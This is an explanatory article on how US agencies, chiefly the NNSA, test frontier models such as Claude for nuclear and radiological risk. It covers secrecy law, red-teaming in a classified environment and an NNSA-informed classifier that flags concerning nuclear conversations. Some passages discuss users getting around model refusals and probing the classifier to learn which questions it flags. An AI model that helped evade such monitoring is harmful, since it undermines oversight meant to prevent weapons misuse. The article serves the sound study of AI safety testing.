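# Government testing of frontier AI models for nuclear and radiological risk

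## Why nuclear weapons knowledge is secret and what that does to a model test

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their developers and some governments test them for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) leads the federal government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to the department's *AI* page. The NNSA maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to keep weapons and weapon materials from spreading. The best-known of these federal tests concern Claude, Anthropic's model family.

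In most fields, a company can hire a specialist to check whether its model gave a correct and dangerous answer. Nuclear weapons specialists hold their knowledge under legal restrictions, and most of the company's own staff are not allowed to see it. Experts disagree about how far this stops a developer from judging its own model, and the answer depends on exactly what the law keeps secret.

### Restricted Data

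The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. *Security Classification of Information*, a history, recounts that Congress kept the strict wartime controls on information and named the protected material "Restricted Data". The 1954 Act, which is still in force, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain forms of uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

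Because the definition covers "all" such information, Restricted Data is secret as soon as someone works it out or writes it down, whereas an ordinary secret is unprotected until an official decides to classify it. Lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified", and releasing it takes an official act. Under DOE's implementing rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification rules on it. The Director considers, among other things, how widely experts already know the information and whether it would help a state or a terrorist group obtain a weapon. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify the information.

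It is less clear how this works for people with no tie to the government. The rule applies to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data. But for information from private sources, outside any government contract, it also requires a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, who cannot delegate it, and a public notice, which need not reveal any details. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, and both predate the question of what status a language model's output has. If a developer's model writes a plausible weapon description on the company's own computers, the developer cannot tell from the rule whether the text is already secret or becomes secret only after the written decision.

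Access to Restricted Data is much more clearly regulated. Under section 145 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, nobody may see it until the government has investigated their character, associations and loyalty and found that access will not endanger national security. *Personnel Security* (2022), an internal Department of Energy (DOE) order, adds the working details. A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible for access. The person must also have a "need-to-know", a concrete reason to see the particular information, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to Restricted Data. DOE grants its own authorisations for that, Q for all levels and L for the lowest.

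Several provisions of the order are a particular burden for AI companies. Only US citizens qualify for clearances, with rare exceptions for foreigners who have urgently needed skills. DOE may not process clearances to build up a pool of cleared employees or in anticipation of unspecified classified work, so a developer needs a definite classified task and cannot have a standing team cleared in case its next model can reveal sensitive weapon information. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024) also requires a clearance for the developer's building and covers checks on foreign ownership and influence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) sets out a permit scheme for private businesses, but the scheme serves civil uses of atomic energy and is poorly suited to testing weapon knowledge.

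Restricted Data is easy to confuse with two other categories, National Security Information and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. National Security Information is the official name for ordinary classified information, which is governed by a presidential executive order. An official has to decide that it needs protection and mark it, and its classification can expire on a set date. Restricted Data never expires in this way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE-Specific Procedures for MDR Requests* (2018), someone who is refused National Security Information by the Department of Energy (DOE) can appeal to an interagency panel, but an appeal over Restricted Data ends inside DOE. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is not classified. According to DOE's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, Congress created the category in 1982,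 amid worry about terrorism, for sensitive material on atomic energy defence programmes that the secrecy rules did not cover. The law restricts its circulation, but a person can hold it without a clearance.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a direct final rule issued in May, would have made the classification rule and several related rules on access and security expire in five years unless the department renewed them. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that DOE withdrew the measure on 9 July after adverse comments, but that a parallel proposal remains open. Expiry would remove procedures but would not end the secrecy, because Restricted Data is defined in the statute.

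### The *Progressive* case

The clearest test of "born secret" came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February its managing editor sent a copy to DOE and asked the department to verify its technical accuracy. Two senior officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data at the Secret level. DOE asked the magazine not to publish those passages and offered to help rewrite them. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, at a meeting on 2 March the editor Erwin Knoll professed disbelief that a writer with Morland's limited background could so readily have reached one of the country's most important secrets. The magazine refused the rewrite, and the government sued.

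The defendants held that the article contained only what any diligent reader could find. The government replied that some of the content was new and that even public information can become secret when someone combines it into something dangerous enough. In late March the trial judge sided with the government and barred publication. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He did not think it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid some unworkable approaches. He also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts and ask the right questions. Warren reasoned that a wrongful ban on publication could be corrected later, but a nuclear war could not.

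The ban lasted only months. The government dropped the case because the information had appeared elsewhere, according to EBSCO. The article ran in the November 1979 issue, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. Warren had expected the dispute to go to the Supreme Court, but it never did, so the case left no higher-court ruling on whether the born-secret doctrine can bind a private author who works from open material.

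*H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report of the time, quotes the government's motion to dismiss the case. In the motion, government lawyers asked the court to keep protecting their secret filings because some were more sensitive than the article itself. To show that a text is accurate and dangerous, an expert has to explain what is right in it and why it matters, and that explanation can easily contain more sensitive information than the text. Anyone who marks a model's answers on weapon design faces the same problem.

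### The weapons laboratories, and the radiological exception

The NNSA can do this marking because it already has the staff, facilities and reference data. It oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Their staff keep the stockpile safe and reliable, largely through computer modelling. The agency also works on detecting illicit nuclear activity abroad. An AI developer would struggle to reproduce any of this, even with security clearances.

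Much less of this secrecy applies to radiological risk, the deliberate spread of radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Restricted Data covers nuclear weapons and special nuclear material, and most radioactive sources in hospitals and industry are neither. DOE's rule also presumes that much of the relevant science is unclassified, including generic weapon effects, civilian power reactors (though not uranium enrichment) and the properties of uranium and plutonium under ordinary conditions. It forbids officials to classify information that bears solely on health or the environment. Radiation medicine and radiation protection could hardly function if that information were secret.

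Information about particular sites is a partial exception. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear activities, to protect the details of how licensees guard their material, including ordinary radioactive sources. Those details are sensitive but are not Restricted Data. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, point out that licensing applications, environmental reviews and court proceedings already put much information about civil nuclear facilities on the public record. They worry that a model could make a mass of such documents usable to people who could not have worked through it themselves. An uncleared tester can still check most radiological answers against published science, so the problem described below arises chiefly with weapon design and the production of weapon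 material.

### What a test needs, and where secrecy gets in the way

Developers look for dangerous capabilities partly by red teaming, in which experts pose as malicious users and try to get harmful output from the model. Developers want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person could achieve with the model than with the sources already available. A useful test therefore needs questions that matter, reference answers, graders who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and a comparison with what a determined person could find without the model.

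Writing the test questions is difficult because knowing what to ask is a large part of the expertise, as Warren observed of Morland. A tester who works from open literature may spend the whole test on famous topics and miss the obscure ones where help would save a weapon builder the most time. A cleared expert would know better, but the expert's list of questions becomes sensitive. Under DOE's rule, a collection of unclassified items can become classified through its selection, arrangement or completeness. A thorough set of questions on weapon design could show a reader which problems a designer has to solve, even if each question is harmless alone.

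Textbooks supply the reference answers for basic physics and chemistry, which the rule presumes to be unclassified. For weapon design, the published record is not a reliable answer key. Warren found that the open literature of 1979 suggested several possible designs for a thermonuclear weapon but nowhere correctly described the type the United States used. A tester using that literature could have confirmed that a model repeated a published design, but not that the design was right. Later leaks and lucky guesses do not solve this problem, because an unauthorised disclosure does not by itself legally declassify Restricted Data.

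Hiring a cleared expert does not solve the problem either. A person with access to Restricted Data who comes across suspected Restricted Data in the open literature "must not confirm or expand upon" its classification status or technical accuracy. DOE reasons that a comment can do more damage than the publication did, because it shows readers where the secret is and confirms that it is true. The provision concerns published material, and it is debatable whether a transcript from a private test counts. But the same reasoning applies, and a cleared expert may not pass Restricted Data to uncleared people anyway. Marking a model's answer "correct" would confirm one guess among many, and marking it "wrong" would also reveal something by ruling a guess out.

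Grading inside the government avoids the ban on disclosure but creates other problems. Staff must protect any document that might contain Restricted Data at the highest level it might need until someone with authority has reviewed it. If no existing guidance covers a model's answer, the question goes to the Director of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether the information is already classified and 90 days to decide on anything new. Those are long waits for a company that wants a result before a launch. Meanwhile, the developer's copy of the transcript remains on ordinary servers, and nobody at the company can tell whether it contains nonsense or classified information.

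Secrecy also limits the comparison of a model's answers with public sources. To say that an answer adds nothing to a published report, a cleared expert would have to confirm that the report contains the classified fact, and the no-comment rule exists partly to keep people from learning where such facts appear. A trial comparing volunteers who use the model with volunteers who use only a library does not help much if the people running it cannot grade the results. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, the best-known attempt to find out how far outsiders could get from open sources, took place inside a weapons laboratory.

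## How the NNSA tests Claude and helped build a filter for nuclear queries

The NNSA cannot share Restricted Data with an ordinary AI company, so Anthropic brought Claude to the agency. From 2024, NNSA staff questioned Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where they could ask about sensitive matters and protect the answers as the law requires. The NNSA then turned what it had learned into a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build software that flags users' worrying conversations with Claude about nuclear topics. Most of the public detail about both projects comes from Anthropic.

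### From a pilot to a standing arrangement

Anthropic has given two starting dates for its partnership with the NNSA. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats that date but links to a company announcement that gives April. In early 2025, Anthropic said that it began working with the NNSA and the national laboratories in April 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. The agreement may therefore date from February and the testing from April, though this is an inference from the wording.

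Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the tests public in November 2024. The first model tested was Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use, which suggests that the model ran in an Amazon cloud for Top Secret work. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before.

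NNSA staff looked for ways people could misuse Claude, for instance to develop weapons. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that there was a national security need to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose "nuclear or radiological risks". Anthropic has said another aim was to find out whether language models could help reduce nuclear dangers as well as add to them.

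The pilot was due to run through February 2025 and included a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model in June 2024, so the NNSA was still testing it many months after its launch. In this case, at least, the release did not depend on the NNSA's findings.

The partnership survived the change of president in January 2025, though Axios had wondered beforehand whether such partnerships would. Early that year the DOE held a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", where researchers from several national laboratories tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on problems from their own fields. The event was more about scientific usefulness than weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic said that the NNSA evaluations were continuing, and the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 still describes the partnership in the present tense.

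Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the company commissioned no new pre-deployment evaluations from outside government partners for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. Anthropic regarded the model as an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4 and considered the earlier assessments still relevant. The public record is vague for other models. The nuclear passages in the cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, published a year apart, are almost identical and give no test date, model version or outcome. They are evidence that the arrangement continued, but not that the NNSA tested either model before its release.

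### What each side sees

According to both cards, the NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic, to protect sensitive nuclear information. The cards do not explain what the metrics measure. Taken literally, the phrase means that Anthropic never sees the experts' questions, Claude's answers or the reasons for the experts' grades, so the company could learn that a model is worrying without learning which answer caused the worry.

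Anthropic does not publish the NNSA's results, according to both cards. Axios reported that the company would not disclose the pilot's findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

The same cards disclose far more about biology. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic asked volunteers to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group of outside participants scored 24% on average with basic internet resources, and another scored 50% with help from a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic had decided in advance that a score of 80% would indicate a more dangerous level of capability. Readers can dispute that threshold or the trial's design, but they can't do the same for nuclear risk because the cards include no scores, thresholds or task descriptions for it.

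It is also unclear whether the NNSA's metrics show if a model has crossed Anthropic's capability thresholds. The Opus 4.6 card sets two for all CBRN weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create, obtain and deploy such a weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic measures this help against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, and for nuclear weapons it relies on its partners' assessments because it runs no nuclear evaluations of its own. But the NNSA may well use a different standard. Because it works against both proliferation and nuclear terrorism, it could reasonably worry about a model that saves an advanced state programme a little time, which would fall below both of Anthropic's thresholds.

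### Testing a model and filtering its users

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced the partnership's second product, a nuclear classifier. This software labels a conversation with Claude as concerning or benign, and Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

The NNSA's red teaming examines how much Claude could help someone who wants a weapon, while the classifier examines what users ask for. A model that could offer no useful help might still receive thousands of alarming questions, so the classifier's accuracy does not measure how much Claude could help a weapon builder.

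Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so when a red teamer gets nothing useful from a model, it may lack the knowledge or it may be refusing to share it. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity in its own CBRN tests by using "helpful-only" versions, which have had their safeguards removed. Public accounts of the NNSA's work do not specify which kind of version the agency received. Axios wrote that the purpose was to make sure Claude was not sharing dangerous information, which would be a test of the finished product. Smith spoke of AI's ability to generate such outputs, which is closer to a test of underlying capability. A reassuring result would mean much less if the NNSA tested the finished product, since users sometimes find ways around a model's refusals.

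Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier has a purpose. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help someone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

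The argument is strong against the idea that Claude might recite a classified document, but weaker against the possibility, raised by the government in the *Progressive* case, that someone could combine public facts into something dangerous. The NNSA is well placed to determine whether Claude can do that, but its answer is not public. A filter could also be useful when the model knows little, because a person who repeatedly seeks help with a nuclear weapon is of interest to the authorities even if the answers are worthless.

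### Building the classifier

To build the filter, Anthropic's staff needed guidance they were allowed to read on what makes a conversation concerning. After about a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave them a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are topics and details that separate possible weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a level Anthropic's team could receive, controlled but not classified, and Anthropic has not published it.

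An indicator as broad as "asks about nuclear weapons" would flag history students, while a very precise one could reveal as much as a thorough set of test questions. The NNSA had to make the list specific enough for software to apply but general enough to share outside the agency, and outsiders cannot judge how much precision it gave up to do so.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier meant to work in real time. They tested it on synthetic prompts written for the purpose, because the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. The NNSA provided some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300 and quotes the company citing privacy as its reason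 for not using real conversations.

Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the labels the prompts should have. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on the agency's feedback, and the two repeated the process.

This procedure avoids much of the problem secrecy creates for grading, because an expert who marks a question as concerning reveals only that the subject is sensitive. But someone who could test the finished classifier with thousands of variations might still learn which questions the NNSA considers concerning. The risk is smaller if users never see the label, as with silent monitoring.

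Anthropic's description of the classifier refers throughout to nuclear weapons. The NNSA's evaluations also cover radiological risk, but the published test figures do not show how well the classifier would recognise it.

### What the test figures imply

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labelled the other 5.2% benign. It wrongly flagged none of the benign prompts, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful, but later corrected the mistake.

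The published percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. This estimate and those below are arithmetic on those percentages, not findings by Anthropic or the NNSA. The classifier made no errors on benign prompts, so all its errors were misses, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73. A set of 300 would have about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones, but the real total was somewhat higher. The smallest set above 300 that reproduces all the published percentages has 312 prompts, 12 of them missed, so the true number of benign prompts is probably close to 81.

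Overall accuracy on a test set like this is hard to interpret. A program that labelled every prompt harmful would have scored 73%. In real use, where almost all conversations are harmless, a program that never flagged anything would be right nearly all the time but useless. The detection rate and the false-positive rate (the share of benign conversations wrongly flagged) are more informative.

The filter missed about 12 of some 230 harmful prompts, so statistical uncertainty alone would allow a true miss rate between roughly 3% and 9%. A person trying to build a weapon would presumably need many conversations, so a single miss might matter little. Misses would matter more if they had something in common, such as an obscure topic or a disguised way of asking, because the same user could then escape notice every time.

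The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but a sample that small establishes only that the false-positive rate is below about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. A classifier with a 3.7% rate would still make no errors on 81 such prompts about one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower.

This range matters because people seeking weapons are rare. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare but high-stakes. If, for illustration, one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, a million conversations would include ten concerning ones, and the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag about 37,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 3,900 would be correct.

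The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. Each entry is roughly how many flagged conversations a reviewer would have to read to find one that was truly concerning, given a detection rate of 94.8%.

| False-positive rate | 1 in 1,000 concerning | 1 in 10,000 concerning | 1 in 100,000 concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the most the test allows) | 40 | 390 | 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 12 | 110 |
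| 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The top row shows the worst case that the test doesn't rule out, rather than an estimate of how the classifier behaves. It is almost certainly too pessimistic for Claude's traffic as a whole. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, since the classifier is meant to distinguish physics students from weapon builders. Most people who use Claude ask about other things, and a conversation about a recipe should be much easier to recognize as benign than one about reactor physics.

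Other features of the test may have made the classifier look more accurate than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that the synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while real exchanges often fall in between. The company also refined the classifier over several rounds, and its account does not say clearly whether the final figures came from prompts that were not used in that process. If the same prompts were used for both, the figures would overstate the classifier's accuracy. To show that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without a single error, and for 0.01% about 30,000. That is a lot for NNSA experts to check by hand, but Anthropic could take many of the prompts from real, obviously harmless conversations without the NNSA's help.

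### The classifier on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The company described the classifier's purpose as monitoring, which means flagging conversations for further examination, and treated nuclear energy as a benign subject. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) differs on both points. It reported that the tool could block concerning conversations and gave building nuclear reactors as an example of one.

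The classifier produced false positives in real use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Another tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, reviewed flagged conversations in groups and, with that added context, correctly identified these as harmless.

If that second review cleared 99% of the false flags and kept all the real ones, the worst case above would improve from one real flag in 3,900 to about one in 40, which a small team could manage. The 99% is hypothetical. Anthropic has not published how many flags the second tool clears, or how many of those are real cases. The Middle East episode also shows that the false-positive rate can change with the news. A rate measured in a quiet month may underestimate the rate in a month when millions of people ask how close a country is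 to building a nuclear bomb.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its own red teamers, who were carrying out routine tests and did not know that it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic does not give the number of prompts or state whether any got through. The prompts were also meant to look dangerous, whereas someone with a real weapons project would have every reason to make the questions look innocuous.

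The examples from this early experience indicate that the classifier can recognise openly concerning requests in live traffic, but needs help to distinguish them from conversations about the news. This is a more modest conclusion than Anthropic's, which was that the classifier "performed well" outside the laboratory. How often it misses a careful user is unknown and would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the conversations that neither the software nor a person noticed.

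### Later use and adoption elsewhere

It is unclear whether the classifier is still running. In a later post about the Genesis Mission, a DOE programme for using AI in science, Anthropic listed the classifier's co-development among its "past projects" with the department. That wording suggests that the joint development had finished, but the classifier could still be in use. The nuclear passage in the Opus 4.6 card mentions the continuing development of "targeted safety measures" with the NNSA but does not name the classifier.

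Later events do not settle the matter. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump had directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. Such an order binds the agencies. Anthropic would not need their permission to keep running software on its own systems, but it would need the NNSA to update the risk indicators or check new labels. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the company was recruiting analysts to prevent nuclear, chemical and biological misuse. The recruiting indicates that Anthropic still watches for such misuse, but not which tools it uses.

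Anthropic hoped from the start that other developers would follow. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to copy, but the NNSA's contribution is harder to replace. Anthropic described its approach as a blueprint for building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". A company without such a partnership would not have the agency's checks on its labels, and it would not have the list of indicators unless the NNSA allowed Anthropic to share it.

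There is no clear evidence that any other developer has adopted the classifier. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* lists shared work on threats, evaluations and safeguards among the aims of the Forum's programme on nuclear risk. The Forum's published research has a somewhat different focus. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Research Update Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) covers civilian nuclear materials and facilities, particularly whether AI could help someone steal material or sabotage a plant. A classifier built to recognise nuclear weapons development might not flag questions about guards, fences and delivery schedules.

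## Which US agencies test models for nuclear risk and which developers they reach

Anthropic's arrangement with the NNSA began as a voluntary agreement. About six months into the testing, the White House told the agency to build a service that could quickly test any frontier model, but that instruction has since lapsed. Most developers that now have a public testing agreement have it with the Commerce Department, which has not reported testing any models for nuclear risk.

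### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became developers' main contact in government and was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before a model's release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act autonomously. Biden expressly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's testing and assigned it to DOE. He assigned classified testing of cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The classified tests were also voluntary for developers.

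DOE, working mainly through the NNSA, had 120 days to "seek to develop the capability" for rapid, systematic tests of whether models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. Strictly read, this required only an attempt. The facilities were to handle unclassified tests as well as tests that used Restricted Data and classified threat information. The NNSA also had to write and update automated evaluations, build an interface for human red teamers, and work out how to move government, proprietary and open-weight models into its facilities securely and lawfully. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them.

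Automation would have been a large change from the Anthropic pilot, in which NNSA staff questioned Claude themselves over many months. With a stored set of questions and a program to grade the answers, an agency can rerun the same test on every new model. If the questions and the grading program stay inside a classified facility, the questions can draw on Restricted Data without the developer seeing them. Human experts would still have to look for anything the stored questions missed.

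Within 180 days, DOE was to use this capability on a frontier model, finishing an initial evaluation within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model "at an appropriate classification level". The 30-day limit therefore excluded the time needed to negotiate access and install the model on a classified system, which could easily take longer than the test. Evaluators were to examine the model without significant modifications and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. The modified version is close to a worst case for a model that customers reach only through a company's servers, but closer to ordinary use for an open-weight model, because anyone with the parameters can make the same changes.

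DOE also had to report to the president within 270 days and then at least once a year. Each report was to summarise every evaluation, recommend any corrective action, including steps to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data, and state whether the testing methods were adequate. The department had 30 days to share results with the AI Safety Institute, as far as secrecy allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to pass the finding on to the developer. An NNSA warning would have reached a company through the institute, which was part of the Commerce Department, although Anthropic says it received metrics and guidance directly from the NNSA.

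### What the next administration kept

The 120-day deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Donald Trump took office, and the other two fell in April and July. His administration therefore had to do almost all the work of building the service, and it left the memorandum in force for more than sixteen months. The public record does not show whether the NNSA met any deadlines or sent the president its reports. Anthropic's accounts indicate that the evaluations of Claude continued during this period, but they do not describe a general service for all developers.

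In mid-2026 the NNSA authorised its first cloud environment for secret information and Restricted Data, with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Its stated purpose is scientific work under the Genesis Mission. It could also make model testing easier, since commercial models already run on commercial clouds, but the agency has not announced that use. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said at an Amazon event that the government could "no longer set the pace" in AI because industry invests so much more.

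On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), he did so because the old memorandum was outdated and had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum mostly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies can get advanced models faster and keep suppliers from switching them off.

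The public text of the new memorandum mentions neither the NNSA nor nuclear risk. It gives the Secretary of Energy a role in several other tasks, including planning access to computing power and setting up exchanges of data and models between agencies. The Secretary is also to help form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI technology, for instance from distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, but the exercises might not cover nuclear risk.

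The new memorandum does not reduce agencies' legal authority, so the NNSA can still evaluate models that developers bring to it. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, which may contain instructions on nuclear testing. But no public instruction now requires the NNSA to test models, finish within 30 days or report to the president every year. The public rules on nuclear testing therefore became weaker, although Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups the memorandum with an executive order from the same week as signs that the administration had become more careful about advanced AI.

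The Department of Energy (DOE) claims on its AI page to lead nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government, a claim that has outlasted the Biden memorandum behind it. The wording comes almost unchanged from DOE's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a press release from the day after the memorandum was issued, which describes this role as one of the tasks Biden had assigned. The AI page states the role as fact and does not cite the memorandum. The claim is still plausible, given the NNSA's expertise, but it establishes only which agency is responsible, not how many models that agency has tested.

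### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remains part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department and the industry's main contact for testing. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they provide for evaluations before and after a model's public release, and for joint research. CAISI also has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which brings the total to five developers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that these two agreements date from August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

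The terms of these agreements would suit nuclear testing quite well. They support work in classified environments, and developers frequently give CAISI model versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testing those versions would keep refusals from hiding what information a model can provide, which may have happened in the NNSA's tests of Claude. Evaluators from other agencies may also take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

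The taskforce would be a natural way for the NNSA to reach developers that have no agreement with it. CAISI could get the model and permission to test it, and cleared NNSA staff could ask the questions that CAISI's own staff may not see. NIST does not say that this has happened, and its announcement mentions only national security risks in general, not nuclear or radiological ones.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by the day it announced its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. None of these evaluations is publicly known to have covered nuclear risk. NIST does not break the figure down by developer or subject, so all of them could have concerned cyberattacks or biology. Biden's memorandum, which assigned nuclear assessment to DOE, was also still in force that day. The figure does not measure what the new agreements have achieved,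 because CAISI did the work before announcing them.

The formal division of responsibilities between the two agencies lapsed a month later with the memorandum, but it continues in practice because secrecy rules still keep uncleared CAISI staff from grading answers on weapon design. CAISI could test models on most radiological questions without the NNSA, but has not announced doing so.

### The June 2026 order on early access

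Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate channel for testing models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the channel, with several White House officials and NIST consulting.

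The departments develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer may then ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a group of early users that the company and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer. The order names no developers, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

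The order gives the NNSA no stated role and does not mention DOE, though the three departments are to coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity, and the order's rules for selecting models fit that description. A model with unusual knowledge of weapon physics but ordinary hacking skills would not qualify for early access. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes, the order gives no public definition of a covered frontier model, so outsiders cannot tell which models fall just short.

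The most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at many things, so a model that crosses the cyber threshold may also interest the NNSA. The government would then already have a copy, and 30 days is the time Biden had allowed DOE for an initial nuclear evaluation. But access under the order is subject to agreed conditions on use and disclosure, and a developer could insist that the government test only for cyber risk. There is also no instruction to involve the NNSA, so its involvement depends largely on whether officials at the other agencies think to ask.

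### The House bill

A bill in Congress would write the testing of AI models for nuclear risk into law. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct the NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9965 on 27 July 2026.

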